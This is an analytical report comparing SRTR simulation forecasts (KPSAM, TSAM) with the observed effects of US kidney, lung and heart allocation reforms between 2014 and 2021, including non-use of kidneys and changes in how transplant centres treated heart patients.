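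## US kidneys: the 2014 allocation system and the 2021 distance circles

The OPTN changed which patients get priority for kidneys on 4 December 2014, and on 15 March 2021 it replaced DSAs with circles around the donor hospital. SRTR ran KPSAM, its kidney and pancreas simulator, before both changes.

### Who moved up the list in 2014

Under the old rules, kidneys went mostly to whoever had waited longest. That worked badly for sensitised patients, who carry antibodies that would attack most donated kidneys. Patients usually develop these antibodies after a pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant. Doctors measure sensitisation with the calculated panel-reactive antibody (cPRA), the percentage of donors whom a patient's antibodies rule out. A patient with a cPRA of 99% can take a kidney from about one donor in a hundred.

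The old rules gave the same extra points to every candidate with a cPRA of 80% or more, which was too much for some and too little for others. *The New Kidney Allocation System (KAS)* (Stewart, Beck and Kucheryavaya, 2016) reports that in the last year of those rules, candidates with a cPRA of 80 to 84% received 57 transplants per 100 years of active waiting, compared with 18 for all candidates and 3 for those with a cPRA of 100%.

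*New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States*, by Israni, Salkowski and colleagues, describes the replacement system. Patients earn one point for each year of waiting. A cPRA of 98% earns 24 points, 99% earns 50, and 100% earns 202, which is more than anyone could earn by waiting. Patients with a cPRA of 100% also come first for kidneys from anywhere in the country, those with 99% for kidneys from their region, and those with 98% for local kidneys.

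Three other changes matter for the forecasts. Waiting time now counts from the first day of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later, which especially helps Black patients, who often join late. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of candidates likely to live longest, who are mostly young. Patients with blood type B, who wait much longer than those with type A, gained priority for kidneys from donors with subtypes A2 and A2B, which many of them can accept.

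### Points or per cent?

Israni and colleagues' paper with these forecasts was accepted for publication in December 2013, a year before the new rules took effect. *Projection versus Reality* (Gustafson, Israni and colleagues, 2016) later checked the forecasts by comparing the first nine months of the new system with the same months a year earlier. The simulations used patients and donors from 2010, and the 2016 paper limited their results to nine months as well.

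Israni and colleagues' abstract gives every change as a percentage without saying of what, but the figures are percentage points of all transplants. For example, the abstract forecasts a 5% increase for blood type B. In the full results, type B patients received 1,369 simulated transplants under the old rules and 1,945 under the new ones, a rise of 42%, while their share of all transplants rose from 12.7% to 17.7%, or 5 percentage points. The forecasts for Black recipients (34.1% to 35.0%), young adults and sharing also match when read as percentage points, as do Stewart and colleagues' shares for the first full year.

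| Share of transplants going to | Forecast change (points) | Observed change (points) | Effect error | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black recipients | +1 | almost +6 | −5 | 6 |
| Hispanic recipients | +0.8 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| cPRA 99% | +0.3 | +2 | −1.7 | 6.7 |
| cPRA 100% | +2 | +9 | −7 | 4.5 |
| Recipients outside the local area | +2 | almost +10 | −8 | 5 |
| Blood type B | +5 | +0.5 | +4.5 | 0.1 |
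| Ages 18 to 34 | +5 | +4 | +1 | 0.8 |

KPSAM correctly predicted the direction of every change. A forecast of no change would have been less accurate in six of the seven rows, but often only slightly. The errors add up to about 28 points for KPSAM and 33 for the no-change forecast.

### Are the forecasts conservative?

Gustafson and colleagues conclude that SAM predictions "tend to be conservative", meaning that the actual changes are usually larger than the predicted ones. They suggest that the program cannot predict new listing and acceptance behaviour and relies on old data.

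Five of the seven rows fit that description, but they are not all independent. Gustafson and colleagues point out that the new rules require local areas to share kidneys with patients at 99% and 100%, so if KPSAM underestimates transplants for those patients, it will underestimate sharing too. KPSAM had already underestimated sharing in a replay of 2010 under the old rules, sending 14.8% of kidneys out of the local area when the real figure was 20.4%.

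The predictions by age can be tested more broadly, because the 2014 paper forecast every age group's share and Stewart and colleagues reported what happened over a full year.

| Recipient's age | Forecast change (points) | Observed change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 18 to 34 | +5.0 | +4.0 |
| 35 to 49 | +2.3 | +3.8 |
| 50 to 64 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| 65 and over | −2.7 | −4.8 |

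KPSAM overestimated three of these shifts and underestimated two, and the total movement between age groups was almost the same in the simulation as in reality, so the predictions were not conservative. A simulator should get this kind of result right, because the rules put younger candidates ahead in the queue for the best kidneys and most centres readily accept those kidneys.

The forecast for blood type B failed because it depended on persuading centres. KPSAM assumed that 70% of type B patients could accept an A2 or A2B kidney. But after the simulations, the OPTN added a condition that each centre must set its own criteria for which patients are eligible. Israni and colleagues mentioned this and some other late amendments, and judged that they would affect few candidates and kidneys. KPSAM had forecast 576 additional transplants for type B patients. In the first year, 34 transplant programmes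 carried out 109 transplants of A2 or A2B kidneys into type B patients, up from 19 the year before.

"Conservative" is therefore a poor general description of these forecasts. For livers, LSAM forecast a much larger fall in geographic variance from acuity circles than the OPTN observed. A committee that assumed forecasts were conservative would also have raised the type B forecast, which was already ten times the actual figure.

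The behavioural explanation also fits some rows better than others. Stewart and colleagues found that the offer rate for Black candidates rose by 20%, while the acceptance rate rose by only 4%. Most of the gain therefore came from a better place in the queue, which KPSAM is supposed to calculate itself. This suggests that the error came more from the 2010 input data, or the way the program represented the rules, than from a change of habits at transplant centres.

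### How much was a temporary surge?

When the rules changed, thousands of highly sensitised patients were already on the list, some of whom had waited many years. Transplants to these patients were likely to surge as compatible kidneys turned up, then decline. Transplant researchers call this a bolus effect.

The surge did happen. Kucheryavaya, Aeder and colleagues (2016), in *99% and 100% CPRA Patients Since KAS*, found that patients with a cPRA of 99% or 100% received 2.3% of kidneys before the change, 17.7% in the first month after it, and about 11 to 12% in months seven to ten. The surge was sharper among people who had spent at least ten years on dialysis, whose share rose from 4 or 5% to a peak of 18.6%, then fell to about 7% by the end of the year. Stewart and colleagues also note that the gain for Black recipients was smaller in the second six months.

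For sensitised patients, though, most of the rise lasted through the first year. They received 13.0% of kidneys that year, up from 2.5%. If 12% was the lasting level, the surge accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 10.5-point rise. The remaining 9.5 points are about four times the 2.3 points that Gustafson and colleagues give as the forecast for the two groups together. The share may have fallen further after the first year, because the number of sensitised patients on the waiting list dropped by 12% during that year.

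The surge doesn't explain the forecast's error. KPSAM starts with a full waiting list and switches to the new rules on the first day, so its simulated nine months should also contain a surge.

In slides for the board meeting that approved the new system, UNOS (2013) compared three KPSAM runs labelled N1, N2 and N3. Patients with a cPRA of 98% or more received 176 transplants in N1 (1.7% of the total) and 1,103 in N3 (10.5%). The slides don't define the runs, but N3 looks like the new system because it shifts kidneys towards younger adults and one slide shows its bolus effect. Kucheryavaya and colleagues likewise recall that analyses for the kidney committee had predicted a substantial increase in these transplants and a possible gradual decline.

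If N3 was the proposal, the board saw a good forecast for these patients, much better than the forecast Gustafson and colleagues evaluated three years later. It is unclear why the two differ so much. Both used the same 122,669 candidates from 2010, so the remaining explanations are the details of the simulated rules or the submodels. KPSAM's reputation for underestimating the gains of sensitised patients depends on which run is used to judge it.

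### Totals and deaths

KPSAM forecast almost no change in the number of transplants (11,531 to 11,599) or in deaths on the waiting list. Transplants rose by 4.6%, but the number of kidney donors rose by 6.2%, which is enough to explain the increase. The death rate on the waiting list hardly changed. KPSAM was right about this even though its simulation of 2010 had produced about 11% fewer deaths than occurred, but a simple forecast of no change would also have been right.

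### Two rounds of modelling for the circles

The 2021 reform kept most of the 2014 priorities but changed how location affects allocation. Kidneys now go first to candidates at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, except that a few groups, such as patients with a cPRA of 100%, keep national priority. Candidates inside the circle get up to two extra points for proximity, each worth a year of waiting. Children and past living organ donors also moved up within the circle.

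SRTR (2018) reported that transplants fell under every circle design in the first simulations, and attributed this to the acceptance submodel. The submodel's data came from a system in which local patients got the first offers, so it contained a strong preference for local kidneys. Circles produce fewer local offers, so KPSAM simulated more refusals. It also stops offering a kidney after 200 refusals, which left some kidneys unused.

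*Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (Castro, 2019), a briefing for the OPTN board, reports that SRTR's analysts reasoned that the preference for local kidneys might disappear along with the local areas. They also noted that they had fitted the submodel only to kidneys that were eventually accepted, so it could not show why kidneys go unused. For the second round, they removed all candidate and distance variables and kept only donor characteristics and the number of earlier offers.

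This was a reasonable repair, but it had a drawback that the briefing doesn't state. If the chance of acceptance depends only on the donor, a kidney needs about as many offers under any set of rules, so the simulation can hardly show that a policy makes kidneys harder to place. In a rerun of the first designs, OPTN reported that total transplants varied by fewer than 100 across all the runs. The briefing to the board said the proposal was not expected to affect the total.

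Within that nearly fixed total, simulated kidney-pancreas transplants rose from 815 to 1,056, and kidney-alone transplants fell from 13,080. Almost every additional simulated kidney-pancreas transplant used a kidney that would otherwise have gone to someone waiting for a kidney alone. The OPTN's paediatric committee worried that some of the patients who missed out would be children.

### What happened after March 2021

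OPTN (2023) compared the two years before the circles with the two years after. The forecasts in the table come from Castro's briefing and are for the design the board adopted.

| Outcome | KPSAM, old to new rules | Observed, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant rate | 11.8 to 11.6 per 100 patient-years | 29.9 to 38.6 per 100 active patient-years |
| Median distance travelled (nautical miles) | 57 to 126 | 71 to 120 |
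| Kidneys travelling more than 250 nautical miles | 18% to 10% | 21% to 15% |

KPSAM correctly predicted that the typical kidney would travel further and that fewer kidneys would travel very long distances, a combination that was not obvious in advance. It overestimated each change by about 40%, which is another exception to the idea that its forecasts are conservative.

The change was larger for children than these medians show. The median distance for their kidneys rose from 29 to 129 nautical miles, and the median time on ice rose from 11.2 to 14 hours. For all recipients, time on ice rose from 17.2 to 19.5 hours.

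KPSAM forecast a slight fall in the transplant rate, but the real rate rose by 29%. (The forecast and real rates also differ in level, mainly because the OPTN counts only the time when a candidate could receive offers.) Little of the rise can be credited to the circles. It reflects a 13% increase in transplants and a 13% decrease in total active waiting time, while the number of kidney donors grew by 19%. With that many more donors, a 13% increase in transplants is disappointing. The "before" period also includes the first year of COVID-19, and the OPTN warns that the policy's true impact may be very hard to determine.

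More donors should help everyone, so comparisons between groups are more informative. KPSAM was again right about direction when it forecast better access for children and for candidates with a cPRA of 80 to 97%. Transplant rates rose by 40 to 62% in the three age groups of children and by 81% among those sensitised candidates, compared with an average of 29%.

### Why more kidneys went unused

Transplants grew more slowly than donors because the share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from 21.1% to 26.0%. The number unused rose from 9,852 in the two years before the distance circles to 14,473 in the two years after. The reason hospitals and procurement organisations recorded most often was that the list had run out without anyone accepting the kidney, and its share rose from 49% to 61% of cases.

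During the public consultation in 2019, the American Society of Transplantation and many other critics warned that with wider sharing, kidneys would spend longer on ice, more would be slow to start working, and more would be discarded. They were objecting to a proposed radius of 500 nautical miles, which the committee cut to 250 largely because of their objections. All three problems still grew after the change, but that doesn't show that the circles caused the increases.

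Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing the Recent Decrease in Utilization of Deceased Donor Kidneys*, tried to separate the causes. They put non-use at 21.2% before the circles and 25.8% after. Had the earlier rate continued, surgeons would have transplanted 2,334 more kidneys by the end of January 2023. The team divided that number as follows:

| Associated with | Kidneys | Share |
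|---|---|---|
| Delays in offer acceptance under the circles | 769 | 33% |
| More donors who were older, had poor kidney function or died of circulatory arrest | 994 | 43% |
| A gradual rise that had begun before the circles | 542 | 23% |

They found no significant overall effect of COVID-19. On these figures, the circles account for about 1.5 of the 4.6 percentage points, or roughly 400 kidneys a year. The largest part comes from procurement teams recovering kidneys they might not have recovered before. As Wood and colleagues say, this benefits patients even if it raises non-use, because some of those kidneys are transplanted.

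The division is an estimate from associations, and its first row is the least certain. A kidney that nobody wants is delayed under any rules, so donor characteristics may explain some of the 769. The count may also miss some of the harm, because staff found ways around the new rules. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* reports that the share of transplants made outside the official order, often to place the kidney before it deteriorated, rose from 1.5% under the 2014 system to 13% under the circles. Without those shortcuts, non-use might have been even higher. KPSAM could not have predicted them because it always follows the list.

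A loss of about 400 kidneys a year is small next to some 20,000 transplants, but it is several times the variation of fewer than 100 in the rerun. The discarded first round had at least correctly predicted a fall. SRTR had good reason to distrust the size of that fall and would have been wrong to present it to the board as a forecast. But the briefing could have included the first round as a pessimistic case alongside the rerun, which was in effect an optimistic one.

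### Testing whether non-use can be simulated

By 2024 the kidney and pancreas committees were planning another reform, which would replace the circles with a single points score, and the OPTN's board had told them to consider non-use. They asked SRTR whether its newer simulator could handle non-use. Weaver and colleagues answered in November 2024 with a test of the simulator, done before any policy forecast.

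The data covered donors from March 2020 to March 2023. Besides the fifth of donors held back for the final comparison, the team planned to set aside another fifth to check each submodel separately. The nine versions of the simulator differed mainly in how they determined that an organ would go unused. Some counted an organ as unused after 100 declined offers and others after 1,000. Others used a statistical model to predict non-use before any offers were made, and some of these models used only the donor's characteristics. The donor-only versions have the same weakness as the 2019 submodel, because a rule that only reorders the candidates cannot change their forecast of non-use.

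For kidneys, SRTR chose a version that allows 1,000 offers and accounts for differences between transplant centres. It slightly overestimated how many kidneys centres use, both overall and in various subgroups, but mostly reproduced the pattern between subgroups. Adding non-use did not clearly worsen its other results. Weaver and colleagues judged this by comparing charts, without setting a numerical threshold.

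That is real progress over a program that could barely capture the problem. But it still tests the error in the level of non-use, and the kidney committee needs to know how non-use will change. The three years of data cover periods before and after the circles were introduced, so SRTR could check whether the chosen version reproduces the rise in non-use from the first year to the second. Even a good result would be weaker evidence than an accurate advance forecast, because the submodels were fitted partly to data on donors from both periods. Counting offers is also an indirect way to represent delay. A kidney deteriorates by the hour, and 1,000 offers can take a short time or a long one, depending on how many centres the staff contact at once.

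The pancreas results were poor whether or not the model included non-use, and they led SRTR to advise against simulation for that organ. This may be partly because procurement organisations can choose between two orders of offers when a donor has both a kidney and a pancreas to give, while the simulator has to follow one. Pancreases had also become harder to place. OPTN's two-year pancreas report (2023) found that non-use rose from 24.8% to 26.9% after the circles and that the median accepting candidate moved from third to fifth on the list. SRTR's advice also casts doubt on the earlier forecast of 1,056 kidney-pancreas transplants that had worried the paediatric committee, since nobody had first checked in this way whether the older program could reproduce the pancreas record.

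## US lungs: the 250-mile circle of 2017

The OPTN spent years debating how far livers and kidneys should travel, but it changed the rule for lungs within a week in November 2017. SRTR simulated the new rule with TSAM, its heart and lung program, only after the rule took effect.

### A lawsuit over four miles

At the time, the OPTN ranked lung candidates aged 12 and over by the lung allocation score (LAS), which ran from 0 to 100 and combined a patient's urgency with the chance of surviving after a transplant. A higher score generally meant a higher risk of dying on the waiting list. But everyone in the donor's DSA received an offer before anyone outside it, whatever their scores.

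*The Lung Lawsuit* (Glazier, 2018) describes the case of Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old on an artificial lung machine in a New York intensive care unit. If lungs became available across the river, less than four miles away, every matching patient in the New Jersey DSA would get an offer before her. Her lawyers asked a federal court to replace DSAs with 500-mile circles.

No court ordered the OPTN to adopt a circle, although accounts of the change often attribute it to a court order. The judge refused a restraining order and gave the Department of Health and Human Services seven days to review the policy. An appeal court cut this to three. The OPTN's executive committee met on 24 November, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and chose a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. The department put it into force immediately.

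In *Review of Lung Allocation Policy by the OPTN/UNOS Executive Committee*, Becker and Shepard (2017) told the department that a 250-mile circle was chosen because it would widen access while limiting the risk of unintended harm to patient groups for whom nobody had modelled the effects. They cited an earlier TSAM study in which broader sharing reduced waitlist deaths, but cited no simulation of the 250-mile circle.

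The OPTN's thoracic committee then requested a simulation because the new rules rested on limited data, according to Skeans, Pyke and colleagues in *Simulation of DSA-free lung allocation*. The results came too late to influence the emergency decision but could still help the committee decide whether to keep the circle. In April 2018, the committee noted that modelling showed fewer deaths with a 500-mile circle, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2018). It voted to keep 250 miles as an interim rule while it studied the alternatives.

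TSAM's most recent input files covered July 2009 to June 2011. Updating them takes a long time, and SRTR could not do it during the emergency, so SRTR simulated a 2017 policy using patients and donors from six to eight years earlier.

### The level and the change

*Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing* (Lehr, Skeans and Valapour, 2020) compared the simulation with the year before the change and the year after it. The simulation included 6,386 adult candidates, and the two real years together included 7,601. The paper averaged ten simulation runs for each set of rules.

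| Per 100 waitlist-years | Old rules | New rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants, simulated | 137.5 | 137.0 | −0.5 |
| Transplants, observed | 206.9 | 202.5 | −4.4 |
| Error for transplants | −69.4 | −65.5 | +3.9 |
| Deaths, simulated | 13.6 | 12.8 | −0.8 |
| Deaths, observed | 15.8 | 16.7 | +0.9 |
| Error for deaths | −2.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |

In the error rows, the figures under each set of rules are level errors, and the figure under "Change" is the effect error.

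TSAM's transplant rate was about a third too low under both sets of rules. Because the two level errors were so similar, they almost cancelled out:

effect error = −65.5 − (−69.4) = +3.9

That is about 2% of the observed rate. TSAM's predictions would have badly misled a committee about how quickly patients would get lungs in 2018, but not about whether the circle would speed up or slow down transplants.

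TSAM's errors in the level of the death rate were smaller, at 14% under the old rules and 23% under the new ones, but they cancelled out less when the two were compared. The simulated death rate fell by 6%, while the real one rose by 6%. The real rise could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that TSAM had the direction wrong. *Monitoring of the Lung Allocation Change, 1 Year Report* (Lehman and Carrico, 2019) covered almost the same two years and estimated the ratio of the new death rate to the old at 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.27. That interval includes both TSAM's ratio of 0.94 and a ratio of 1, which would mean no change.

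### Why the levels were wrong

Lehr and colleagues attribute the low transplant rate mainly to the age of the data. The number of lung donors grew by 41% between 2011 and 2018, partly because of deaths in the opioid epidemic. Surgeons also increasingly used machines that keep donated lungs working outside the body. On the waiting list, the share of candidates aged 65 or over rose from 18.5% to 30.9%, and the share with an LAS of 40 or more rose from 30.2% to 38.5%.

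The team gives two reasons for the difference in deaths. The real candidates were sicker, and TSAM counts a transplant instead of a death when a candidate accepts a simulated offer before the recorded date of death.

Registry figures in the same paper help separate the effect of old data from faults in the program. The national transplant rate was between 87 and 103 per 100 waitlist-years in 2009 to 2011 and had reached 173 by 2017, a rise of at least 68%. These figures seem to count waiting time differently from the comparison, but an increase that large is more than enough to explain why TSAM's transplant rate was a third too low. The death rate, however, stayed between 15.1 and 17.9 throughout, so TSAM's 13.6 was probably too low even for the years it simulated, and newer data alone would not correct it.

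The counting rule can only be part of the explanation. A simulated transplant should be able to save someone who actually died, but another patient then loses the lung they actually received, and some of those patients should die in the simulation. The simulated death total is too low only if too few of them die. That would suggest a problem with the later medical histories that analysts construct for these patients, which are guesses about what would have happened without the transplant.

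The team urged SRTR to update TSAM's data before simulating further changes. A later study led by Valapour used candidates from 2018 and 2019 to model the composite score that replaced the circle in 2023.

### Who was supposed to gain

TSAM also forecast that the circle would raise transplant rates for group D and for patients with high scores, and lower them for group A and for patients with scores of 30 to 34. Group D, the largest of the OPTN's four lung disease groups, covers restrictive diseases, mainly pulmonary fibrosis. Group A covers obstructive diseases, mainly chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and its patients tend to have low scores.

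Lehr and colleagues report that the predicted changes for groups A and D, and for patients with scores of 50 or more, did not occur. The OPTN's monitoring allows a closer look, especially since *Monitoring of the Lung Allocation Change, 2 Year Report* (Goff and Wilk, 2020) extended it to two years before and after the change.

| Patients | Forecast for transplant rate | Observed, one year | Observed, two years |
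|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | fall | −5% | +2% |
| Group D | rise | −4% | +4% |
| LAS 30 to 34 | fall | −7% | +3% |
| LAS 40 to 49 | rise | −11% | no change |
| LAS 50 to 59 | rise | +8% | +9% |
| LAS 60 to 69 | rise | +26% | +50% |
| LAS 70 and over | rise | −6% | +13% |

TSAM predicted the direction correctly in four of the seven rows after one year and in four after two years, but not the same four. Chance could explain every one-year figure in the table. TSAM's predictions fit an earlier count less well. Lehman, Uccellini and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Removing DSA as a First Unit of Lung Allocation*, found that after nine months the transplant rate for patients with scores of 40 to 50 had fallen by 15%, more than chance would easily explain.

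The forecast for the most urgent patients deserves more credit than Lehr and colleagues gave it. For patients with scores of 60 and over, TSAM predicted a 15% rise in the transplant rate, and the team observed an 11% rise. The observed rise was not statistically significant, so chance can't be ruled out from one year of data, but the forecast was much closer to the observed figure than a forecast of no change would have been.

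The second year of data strengthens the case. Goff and Wilk call only the rise for scores of 60 to 69 significant, because they require that the confidence intervals before and after the change not overlap, which is a stricter test than usual. In a direct comparison of the rates before and after, a difference as large as the one for scores of 70 and over would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Both gains were also larger than the 6% rise in the overall transplant rate, so a general increase in supply doesn't fully account for them.

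One year was too short to judge the change, as deaths among these patients show. In the first year, the death rate for patients with scores of 60 to 69 fell from 91 to 34 per 100 patient-years. Over two years, it fell from 69 to 48, and the drop was no longer significant.

For groups A and D, how accurate TSAM looks depends on the measure. Group A's share of all transplants fell by 2.5 percentage points in both the simulation and the first real year. Group D's share rose by 1.8 points in the simulation and 2.3 in reality. TSAM would look excellent if it were scored by shares, as Gustafson and colleagues scored the kidney forecasts.

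But the near-perfect match in shares was partly luck, because shares also depend on who is waiting. The number of group D candidates who spent time on the list grew by 8% in the first year, compared with 2% for group A, whereas TSAM used the same candidates under both sets of rules. Transplant rates account for this difference. In the simulation, the number of group D transplants for each group A transplant rose by 13%, but the real ratio between the two groups' transplant rates rose by less than 2%, after one year and after two.

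Lehr and colleagues suggest that a February 2015 revision of the LAS contributed to the error. After the revision, waiting times shortened, the number of group D candidates stabilised and extremely high scores became less common. TSAM's patients all came from before the revision.

TSAM predicted no change in the transplant rate at centres that perform fewer than ten transplants a year, but the rate fell. It also predicted a rise at centres that perform more than 75, where the team found no significant difference. Like LSAM, TSAM leaves out differences in how centres respond to offers. However, the small centres had only 152 of the 7,601 candidates, and their decline may not reflect a lasting effect.

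### How much credit for predicting no change?

Lehr and colleagues conclude that TSAM was a "reliable predictor" of the circle's effects because it correctly showed no meaningful change in overall transplant or death rates. The naive forecast of no change does about as well. Its effect errors are +4.4 for transplants and −0.9 for deaths, compared with +3.9 and −1.7 for TSAM.

Because its donors were fixed, TSAM could hardly have produced a large change in total transplants, and the simulated total went from 3,486 to 3,497. Correctly predicting little change is therefore weak evidence that the program can predict the effects of a policy. In reality, supply grew, and over two years the number of transplants rose by 9% and the transplant rate by 6%. Goff and Wilk describe the rise in the rate as not significant because the intervals overlap, but the intervals they print do not overlap. The one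 before the change ends at 210.2, and the one after it starts at 210.6.

An earlier check by SRTR staff and colleagues was even easier to pass. *Simulation vs. Reality* (Skeans, Pyke and colleagues, 2019) compared TSAM with the first eight months under the circle. In both, patients with higher scores had higher transplant and death rates, and the paper concluded that TSAM remained valuable. But a system that gives lungs to high-scoring patients first should produce this pattern of transplants with or without the circle. The check tested whether TSAM could reproduce differences between patients under one policy, not the effect of changing that policy.

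Lehr and colleagues defend TSAM by saying that SRTR did not build it to predict exact rates, and that its value lies in "predicting trends in waitlist outcomes in one group relative to another." This is a good response to criticism of the gap between 137 and 207, but a weak one to the errors for groups A and D, because TSAM is supposed to predict how such groups compare. The forecast for the most urgent patients best supports the defence, though the paper counts it among the failures. Two of the paper's three authors worked with SRTR, and one of them, Skeans, had also led the team that presented the forecast.

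The 500-mile circle would have been a harder test of the simulation, because its forecast differed clearly from no change. Skeans and colleagues simulated 487 waitlist deaths under the old rules, 464 under the 250-mile circle and 397 under the 500-mile circle, a drop of 18% from the old rules. The OPTN never adopted the wider circle, so nobody could check that forecast.

### Distance and fairness between centres

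The clearest effects of the 250-mile circle were on travel, which the published TSAM comparisons did not cover. The median distance between donor hospital and transplant centre rose from 114 to 166 nautical miles in the first year, and the number of transplants within the donor's own DSA fell by 59%. In *Effects of broader geographic distribution of donor lungs on travel mode* (2021), Lehr, Skeans and colleagues used driving and flying times to estimate that the share of lungs travelling by air rose from 61% to 76%. They also estimated that procurement costs rose by an average of $1,264 per transplant.

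The published forecasts also did not measure the inequality that had prompted the lawsuit. *Did the 250 Nautical Mile Circle Work?* (Kosztowski, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calculated the factor by which a candidate's transplant rate would typically rise if they moved to a centre with a higher rate. This factor was 2.07 before the change and 2.23 after it, so the circle had not reduced the differences between centres.

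## US hearts: the six urgency levels of 2018

A heart patient's place in the queue depends largely on treatment, which the doctor chooses, whereas doctors have little control over a liver patient's MELD score because it comes from blood tests. In October 2018, the OPTN introduced rules that gave high priority to patients on temporary heart pumps. SRTR had forecast the effects with TSAM, assuming doctors would keep treating patients as before.

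### Priority by treatment

Active adult candidates used to have one of three statuses: 1A, 1B or 2. Status 1A, the most urgent, covered patients with very different risks. *Proposal to Modify the Adult Heart Allocation System* (Uccellini, 2016), a briefing for the OPTN's board, put six-month mortality on the waiting list at 4.8% for status 1A patients with an infected implanted pump and 35.7% for those on ECMO, a machine outside the body that does the work of the heart and lungs.

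The new rules have six statuses:

| Status | Typical patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, or with surgically implanted pumps for both sides of the heart that keep them in hospital |
| 2 | On a balloon pump in the aorta or another temporary pump inserted through a blood vessel |
| 3 | On high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, with constant monitoring |
| 4 | Stable with a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump that patients can take home, or on lower doses of the drugs |
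| 5 | Also waiting for another organ |
| 6 | All other active candidates |

The OPTN also began sharing hearts over a wider area. A status 1B patient in northern New Jersey used to get an offer before a status 1A patient 25 miles away in New York City. Under the new rules, patients with status 1 or 2 within 500 miles of the donor hospital come before local patients with status 3.

Ranking patients by treatment gives doctors a reason to choose the treatment that ranks highest. Public commenters warned that doctors would use more ECMO and balloon pumps, which are fairly easy to insert. In response, the OPTN's thoracic committee tightened the criteria, so patients on these devices now have to show signs of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep other organs working. Priority lasts 7 days for ECMO and 14 days for a balloon pump, unless a regional review board extends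 it.

The committee kept balloon pumps in status 2 because patients on them had died at about the same rate as others in that group. But that rate came from years when using a pump did less to shorten a patient's wait for a heart. Once a pump gets patients a heart much sooner, doctors may use it for people who are less ill, and the old death rate would then no longer apply to patients on pumps.

### What TSAM forecast

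OPTN's *HR2015_01 Analysis Report* (2015), which SRTR prepared, used donors and candidates from July 2009 to June 2011. The table shows its results for the old rules and for six urgency levels, with and without wider sharing.

| Outcome over two years | Observed, old rules | TSAM, old rules | TSAM, six levels | TSAM, six levels and wider sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 743 | 710 | 676 | 657 |
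| Deaths per 100 patient-years in the first year after transplant | 10.3 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Transplants to adults on balloon pumps | 161 | 112 | 240 | 358 |
| Transplants to adults on ECMO | 11 | 5 | 19 | 31 |

The OPTN adopted a sharing order somewhere between the two simulated designs, so the forecast is about 5 to 7% fewer deaths on the waiting list and a death rate after transplant about 3 to 9% higher. Colvin, Skeans and colleagues (2016), in *Thoracic Simulated Allocation Modeling (TSAM) of Broader Sharing*, described mortality after transplant as similar under the old and new rules. Uccellini's briefing acknowledged that this mortality might rise slightly among the most urgent patients, a risk the committee considered acceptable.

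TSAM replays the treatment in each patient's record. Simulated transplants to patients on balloon pumps tripled with no increase in pump use, because more hearts arrived on days when a patient's record showed a pump. SRTR warned in its report that TSAM does not predict changes in how centres list patients.

With wider sharing, patients on balloon pumps received 9% of simulated adult transplants, and patients on ECMO received 0.8%. *Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation* reports that among actual recipients from October 2018 to June 2021, 26.8% had a balloon pump while they waited and 4.9% had ECMO. The definitions may differ, and balloon pumps may already have become more common between 2011 and 2018, so this gap alone doesn't show that the rules changed treatment.

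### How treatment changed

*Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,567 patients who joined the list between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 who had joined in the same months a year earlier. The researchers used the earlier patients' treatment, diagnosis and measurements of heart function to work out which of the new statuses they would have had.

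Like TSAM, this reclassification assumes that treatment stays the same, but it uses patients from only a year earlier, so old data can't explain much of the difference. The share of new patients with status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected, while the shares with statuses 3, 4 and 6 were lower. Use of balloon pumps at listing rose by 4 points and ECMO by 1.2 points, and use of low-dose heart drugs fell by 18 points.

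Much of the rest probably came from exceptions, in which a centre asks a review board to grant a status whose criteria the patient doesn't meet. The share of listings with an exception rose by 12 points, although one aim of the reform was to make exceptions less common. Exceptions were attractive because the patient holds the requested status while the board considers the case and may receive a heart before it decides. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) reports that exceptions for the top four statuses remained frequent.

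A comparison of one year with the next cannot rule out a general shift in medical practice. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) includes a comparison group. It covered 384 admissions for cardiogenic shock caused by worsening heart failure, at 14 cardiac intensive care units. Seven units were at US transplant centres. The comparison group was the other seven, which were at US hospitals that do not perform transplants or at Canadian hospitals, which the US rules do not cover.

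| Patients who received a temporary pump | Before October 2018 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transplant centres | 25.4% (32 of 126) | 42.6% (52 of 122) | +17.2 points |
| Other hospitals | 24.5% (13 of 53) | 24.1% (20 of 83) | −0.4 points |

This is good evidence that the rule caused the change. A better device or new research on treating shock should have affected both groups, which had started at almost the same level, but only doctors at US transplant centres could move a patient up the queue by inserting a pump. The study also counted everyone admitted with this kind of shock, whether or not they were on the waiting list, so a change in who joined the list could not have produced the result by itself.

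The counts are small, however, and a rough calculation from them gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 36 percentage points for the difference between the two changes. Hospitals without a transplant programme may also have started sending more of their likely candidates to transplant centres, though the increase at those centres remained after adjusting for differences between patients. The case for a behavioural response is strong mainly because this comparison agrees with the national listing data and with what commenters had predicted.

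The higher statuses had also filled up after the previous major reform, in 2006. Between July 2006 and November 2015, the share of active candidates with status 1A or 1B rose from 26% to 70%, according to Uccellini's briefing. The spread of implanted pumps probably explains some of this, and the figures don't show whether doctors were responding to the rules. Still, the rise gave the committee a reason to doubt that treatment would stay the same.

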